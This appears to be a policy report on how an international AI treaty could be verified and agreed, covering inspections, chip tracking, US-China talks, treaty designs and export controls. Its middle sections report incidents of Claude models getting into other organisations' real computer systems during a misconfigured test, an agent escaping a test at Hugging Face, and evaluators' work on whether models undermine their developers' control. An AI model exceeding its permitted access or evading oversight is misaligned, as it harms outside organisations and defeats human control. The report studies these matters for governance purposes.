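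*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that enters and leaves a cluster of chips when neither side trusts the other's equipment. The recordings would be raw evidence for inspectors to analyse, and the method does not help find hidden chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that treaty proposals depend on technology that is not yet good enough, including chips that measure their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

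### Staff, and six layers of evidence

Getting information from staff requires no new technology. A whistleblower programme would let employees report violations confidentially and protect them afterwards. Inspectors could also interview engineers separately and compare their accounts. A very large secret training run would involve many people, any of whom might reveal it, but a government could choose loyal staff for a smaller one and threaten their families.

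*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines these methods into six layers. It first lists four things that inspectors would have to establish: that declared training and outputs came about as claimed, that declared models have the required properties, that known data centres have no unexplained use, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. The first layer is security features built into the chips. The next two are external devices, one that intercepts data passing between chips and one that measures things such as power use. The last three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

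Baker and colleagues intend each layer to be able to verify an agreement on its own once fully developed. Weaker layers could also be enough in combination. In one of the earlier examples based on Barrett's model, inspectors had to catch at least 35 per cent of cheats. One layer that caught 30 per cent would fall short, but two such layers, if independent, would catch 51 per cent, and six would catch 88 per cent. Real layers would be less independent, because a government that silences its engineers defeats both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

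| Method | Available now? | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in declared data centres | Yes | Access to the buildings |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Mostly | Protection for staff; nobody knows how well they would work |
| Satellite images | For sites above about 10 megawatts | A way to recognise smaller sites |
| Register of new chips | Technically feasible | Cooperation from a few manufacturers and their governments |
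| Separate processor beside each chip | No | Under two years for one version |
| Devices that intercept data or measure power | No | Research, manufacture and testing |
| Re-running declared training | No | Computers that both sides trust, and defences against spoofing |
| Security features built into chips | Some are already common | Protection against a determined government, perhaps new chips |

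Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research before they could be used. Baker and colleagues give no dates, but they expect determined governments to be able to get around verification features built into chips and devices attached to them until there is substantial progress. If governments wanted to verify an agreement in 2027, they would have to rely mainly on inspectors who count chips, employees who share information, and spies.

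### Chips compared with chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention faced some of the same difficulties, but an AI agreement would be easier to verify in some respects. Only a handful of companies can make frontier chips, whereas thousands of plants can make dangerous chemicals. The largest data centres are also visible from space, while a workshop for nerve agent can be small.

The other comparisons mostly favour chemicals.

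| | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate uses | Some agents, such as sarin, have almost none | The same chips train a banned model and serve customers |
| Secrets at risk during inspection | Production records | The model itself, which a thief can copy |
| Stockpiles | Inspectors can weigh them and watch their destruction | Inspectors can count chips, but a model can exist in any number of copies |

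A compute limit would work like the Chemical Weapons Convention's reporting thresholds, but it is a rougher guide to danger because the number of operations used in training does not determine what a model can do.

Secrecy would probably cause the sharpest disputes. Managed access protects secrets unrelated to the inspection, but in a data centre the thing to inspect and the secret to protect may be the same file. This is an extreme case of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between confirming compliance and exposing too much. Baker and colleagues want equipment that would reveal only an agreed fact, such as whether a run stayed below the limit, and not the model itself. Governments would still have to decide what to do about suspicious undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections of such sites, but the procedure has never been used.

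### Smaller runs and copied models

A fixed limit on computing becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 290,000 H100s for 100 days now would need about 11,000 after three years, close to the size of the smallest data centre that satellites reliably recognise, and about 3,600 after four. Governments could lower the limit each year, but every reduction would bring more buildings under inspection and make more countries able to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail well before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of declared sites.

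Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the same problem for two rival countries that agree to pause. Computers keep improving during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes work catches up with the frozen frontier sooner, and its rival has less time to react. In the model, the agreement holds until either country would have to spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating, which takes 18.9 months in one numerical example. The figure depends on the example's assumptions, but it suggests that governments should decide before a pause begins how they will tighten inspections.

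Distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, is a more immediate threat to inspections. Scher and Thiergart give the example of sites with about 5,000 chips each. Fifty-eight such sites could hold the 290,000 H100s from the worked example, and each site would draw about 5 megawatts, too little for satellites to recognise reliably. Inspectors could limit the connections between registered sites, but not between chips they had never found. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards, which better methods of distributed training might also make useful.

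Someone who copies a finished model can skip the large training run. The strictest proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison also limits later training of an existing model, to 10²³ operations. The 100 chips in a container could perform that many in a month. Aarne and Petrie point out that a thief might need to break into only one protected device to extract a model. Scher and Thiergart favour keeping the model's files inside a closely watched data centre with strict security. Inspections could not bring back a model whose developer has already published its files.

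Limits on training also do nothing about harm from models trained within the rules. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic's partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had misconfigured the test. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts containing the fourth incident, from January, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

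Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. An inspector checking a rule on internal use would therefore have plenty of evidence, but would probably need an AI model to read it and would depend on the company to hand over every record.

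### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test models shortly before release, if at all. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and now works inside OpenAI, has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

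METR's October 2026 review shows how much an outsider can learn from a company's own report. Anthropic had published a risk report in August arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

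Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because the company's training and safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Relying on such reports to verify a treaty might lead to the right conclusion for a while, but for a reason that would stop applying as models improved.

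On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can still require redactions.

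The first results of closer access came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of AI speeding up its own development too fast for people to control was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's opinion is now better informed, but outsiders can see less of the evidence behind it. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions had affected them.

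Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, thinks it is too early to speak of verifying safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can so that scientists can develop common standards. If she is right, governments would have to agree on safety tests before a treaty could require companies to pass them, but a treaty could require companies to run tests and report the results to an inspector without that agreement.

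OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo staff are to spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the scheme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

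Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly what limited its work, and it soon used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Apollo may now be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it if they did.

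## Which states would have to join an AI treaty, and what would keep them in it?

The United States and China could together stop most frontier AI development, because nearly all the leading developers and most of the largest data centres are in those two countries. A few other states matter because they make the chips or the machines that print them.

| Part of the industry | Main states | Share |
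|---|---|---|
| Developers | United States, China, Europe | 40, 15 and 3 of the notable models released in 2024 |
| Large AI computing clusters | United States, China | About 75% and 15% of capacity in March 2025 |
| Advanced processors | Taiwan | Almost all, from TSMC |
| Fast memory for AI chips | South Korea, United States | Almost all, from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Finest lithography machines | Netherlands | All, from ASML |

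The model count comes from Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025). Pilz and colleagues (2025) estimated the computing shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, from a sample that covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. Both sources are more than a year old. Gulf states have since begun building very large data centres, so the United Arab Emirates may soon belong in the table.

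Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes the chips but could hardly ratify a UN treaty. It is not a UN member, China claims it as its own territory, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a customs territory, three weeks after China joined. An AI treaty could do the same, or its members could leave Taiwan outside and obtain TSMC's production records through trade rules.

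### How many states a compute limit brings in

The number of states that have to join depends on the treaty's compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals whose thresholds for regulation run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. A single H100 chip, at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, performs 10²¹ operations in about a month. Universities and small companies almost anywhere could do that, so a treaty with the lowest threshold would need very broad membership from the start. Reaching 10²⁵ operations takes thousands of chips, and far fewer countries have developers that could assemble them.

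A treaty could therefore begin with a high limit and few members. The limit would have to fall over time, because better training methods make a fixed limit less useful each year. Most of the proposals provide for regular revision, in one case at an annual meeting in Geneva, and each cut would increase the number of states whose membership matters. Broad membership would therefore add little at first but might matter a great deal after a few years.

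States left out at the start may refuse to join later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed nuclear weapons only to the five states that had tested them before 1967. India called this discriminatory, stayed out, tested a device in 1974 and is now a nuclear power. Most other states accepted the treaty, so unequal terms do not necessarily make a treaty fail.

Nighat Dad, a former member of a UN panel on AI, said that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). She thought the UN's task was to make sure that everyone else was not merely the track for the race.

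### What Washington and Beijing have said

France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to call a meeting on frontier AI on 23 September 2026. It was the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said rapid progress was no reason to pause, Xinhua reported. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to set its own controls. France and Britain argued for stronger oversight, and the French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, urged governments to write common rules at the UN.

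China's ambassador, Fu Cong, sounded much friendlier to a treaty. According to Xinhua, he wanted AI governed mainly through the UN, under a global framework with broad consensus, and he wanted humans to keep the final decision over military AI. But he said that every state may choose its own AI products, and he objected to exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. Most of this would restrain American policy more than Chinese developers. Judging by the climate talks, a framework that needs broad consensus would also take years to negotiate.

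Fu invited other states to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and is now based in Shanghai. He described it as the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly developing countries, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The organisation gives China an existing place to negotiate. But Fu presented it as an open platform for cooperation and proposed no limits on training, so a government could belong to it without changing how its developers work.

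The 20 states whose leaders signed the Call for Control, the September appeal for mandatory testing, are closer to wanting binding rules. They include Canada, where the developer Cohere is based, and the United Arab Emirates, which has new data centres, but none hosts a leading laboratory's headquarters. Their best leverage may come through the European Commission, whose president also signed, because companies want access to the European market.

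### The incident channel and the Shenzhen talks

The US and China have gone further with each other than either has at the UN. Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in May 2026 and agreed to start talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington that September, they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The two official texts, compared in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "SI" (super intelligence, Trump's preferred name) where the Chinese text has "AI".

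The July breach at Hugging Face shows why a channel between governments would be useful. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick message from Washington could explain what had happened and help the Chinese engineers stop the agent.

But neither text defines an incident or requires either side to report one. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, asked the Security Council for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

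The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover shared testing methods as well as the alert channel. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition.

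The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, the understanding is low on obligation, precision and delegation.

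Even so, the talks have gone better than the previous attempt in Geneva in May 2024, when the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this mismatch and lists questions the new dialogue still has to settle, including open-source models, American chip controls and how to bring in other countries.

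### Four designs for a treaty

Researchers and campaigners have proposed AI treaties that differ mainly in which states must join first and what happens to a state that refuses. The table compares four designs.

| Design | Who joins first | Penalty | Exit | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | States whose developers exceed a compute threshold | An order to pause development | A state could leave to escape a pause | Nobody can yet certify that a model is safe |
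| US–China core | The two leading states | The other side resumes its own work | Probably short notice, as in arms control | Either state can end it, and the rest have no say |
| Certification club | States that control enough chips or customers | Loss of trade in AI products | Leaving brings the same loss | China could lead a rival club |
| Draft ban on superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | Sanctions, and in the last resort sabotage or force | A year's notice, with proof that the state cannot build the banned systems | Governments do not want it |

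Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which development above a compute threshold would require audits of the model, the company's security and its management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk were unacceptable. A government that doubts the danger can sign this treaty more easily than a ban, because it expects the audits to find no unacceptable risk.

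Deciding what counts as a warning is difficult. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, adds that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe, but one that shows the skill is not necessarily dangerous. A company facing a pause would surely make that argument. Righetti proposes tests that would convince almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts to make a biological weapon. Governments could agree on a few such trials before they know whose model will be found dangerous.

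The national institutes that audit AI models would have to trust one another. Each may be able to examine the most sensitive parts only of models developed in its own country, so the United States would have to accept a Chinese audit of a Chinese model. China has no single official institute, but researchers have identified five Chinese bodies that together do similar work. A state would have most reason to leave the treaty just after one of its developers was ordered to pause. If the treaty let states leave on six months' notice, the pause might last only six months. Drafters could reduce this problem by keeping a pause in force until the auditors lifted it, even for a state that was leaving.

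The campaign group PauseAI proposes that the United States and China join first, followed by the European Union. Two states can monitor each other and respond to a violation in kind. This keeps the threat credible in Barrett's sense, because each would stop cooperating if the other did. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on this in their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The treaty allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, and the United States left under that clause in 2002.

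Retaliation in kind is a worse remedy for AI than for missile defences. If China discovered that an American company had secretly trained a banned model, it could resume its own training, but it would be months behind and the world would have two dangerous programmes instead of one. A core treaty would therefore need early detection more than heavy penalties.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a small core of states and later gained wide membership. It took effect once three named states, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and 40 others had ratified it. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by the United States, China and a modest number of other states. Either of those two could still block it, but it would avoid the problem that has stalled the nuclear test ban treaty, which cannot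 take effect until 44 named states have all ratified it.

Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify whether a state enforces agreed safety standards on its companies, a proposal Scholefield and colleagues also review. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Because the certificate would cover states rather than companies, even a careful company in an uncertified state would lose sales, and so would have a reason to lobby its government to join. American chemical manufacturers lobbied their government to join the Chemical Weapons Convention.

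Other proposals rely more on rewards. Villalobos and Maas suggest market access and a share of AI's benefits. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) would have the United States and its allies regulate their own developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely and stop non-members from undercutting them. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries help with civilian nuclear energy. Some designs in Scholefield and colleagues' review would go further by allowing the most powerful models only in a joint international laboratory, which would give members a stake in technology they could not build alone.

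A club works only if membership is worth more than the alternative. Chinese developers already publish strong models that anyone can download, and at the Security Council Fu encouraged open-source release. If a developing country were offered American models on condition that it accept inspections, it could take the Chinese ones with no conditions. If China stayed out, the club might end up as one of two blocs, each with its own standards. Beijing would also call the club an exclusive "small circle", and there would be some truth in that criticism.

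**The draft ban on superintelligence.** The strictest of the four comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. The institute thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor much smaller runs, track chips and ban some kinds of research.

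Its exit rule lets a state leave on a year's notice, as under the Paris Agreement, but during that year the state must help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to build the banned systems afterwards. If it doesn't, the remaining members may treat it as a threat and respond with measures ranging from trade sanctions to disabling its hardware. This closes the loophole Canada used when it withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol to avoid a penalty, but it also means that governments must accept, when they join, that they can never freely leave.

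Other members would be very unlikely to bomb a data centre in the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons, so the penalties would deter smaller states much better than the two that matter most. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The draft is still useful as a list of what a strict ban would require.

### Chips as a penalty for staying out

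The United States already has something like a penalty for countries that stay outside a treaty. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. The developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

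US chip export controls hurt China, but they do not yet work as a treaty penalty because China cannot end them by joining a treaty. A state outside the Chemical Weapons Convention can escape its trade limits by ratifying it, but no American rule offers China chips in return for inspections or safety tests. Trump has been willing to trade the controls for other things. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

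Critics think the controls feed the rivalry a treaty is supposed to calm. Asia Times describes a Chinese consensus that more curbs will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Fu returned to the subject at the Security Council on 24 November, five days after the new rule took effect. He urged states not to erect technological barriers or define national security too broadly, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

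As China learns to make more of its own chips, the threat of cutting off foreign chips weakens, and a register of foreign-made chips would miss more factories. Supporters of export controls can answer, perhaps rightly, that China would pursue its own chips even without the controls, and that a slower rival gives American developers more room for caution. The controls would be most useful as a bargaining tool in the next few years, while Chinese factories are still behind.

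Congress may take away the option of trading chip export controls for a treaty. As of 3 December it was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). If it wrote the controls into law, a president could no longer promise to lift them. The United States can't really use the controls both to bargain for a treaty and to slow Chinese AI permanently.

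Withholding chips would be a poor penalty against the United States, whose companies design most of them. In theory Taiwan and the Netherlands could withhold production, but both depend on American military protection. China could restrict exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and it announced sweeping controls on them in October 2025. Three weeks later China and the United States agreed to a trade truce, which they extended in Shenzhen. Europe could close its market to developers that ignore the rules. None of these penalties is certain to outweigh what an American government might think it would lose by slowing AI development.

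### Getting an AI treaty through Washington

An American president could send an AI agreement to the Senate as a treaty, ask both houses of Congress to authorise it, or sign it alone. Signing alone would probably be enough to set up an incident channel.

The first American and Soviet agreements on strategic weapons, in 1972, used two of these routes. The Senate approved the treaty on missile defences by 88 votes to 2, while both houses of Congress approved the companion limits on offensive missiles by joint resolution. An AI agreement could also be approved by joint resolution. If it significantly limited American armed forces or weapons, a president could not make it alone, because a Cold War statute requires a treaty or an act of Congress for such limits.

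Inspections in the United States would need legislation. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it required a warrant if a company refused inspectors entry. Data centres also belong to private companies, which would surely ask for at least the same protection.

US politics look unfavorable to a treaty at the moment. Kratsios's speech leaves little room for an international inspectorate, and Trump promised six days later not to limit AI development. But the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 with industry's support, and parts of the AI industry also want international measures. Amodei told the Security Council that states should begin with narrow agreements everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments. Altman wanted common standards and fast incident reporting. A 1972 treaty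 already bans biological weapons, so such a narrow agreement might win 67 Senate votes because it would require little new from governments. Its effect would depend on whether it also made governments responsible for what their companies' models help other people do.

Senate approval would not keep the United States in an AI treaty. Presidents of both parties have left treaties without asking the Senate, and the courts have not stopped them. Congress has tried to prevent this once, with a December 2023 law that bars the president from withdrawing from NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested that law in court. Legislators could attach the same condition to an AI treaty. They could also write the treaty's duties into an ordinary statute that fines companies for violations and stays in force after a withdrawal until Congress repeals it. The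 EU's carbon market similarly continued after the Kyoto limits ended.
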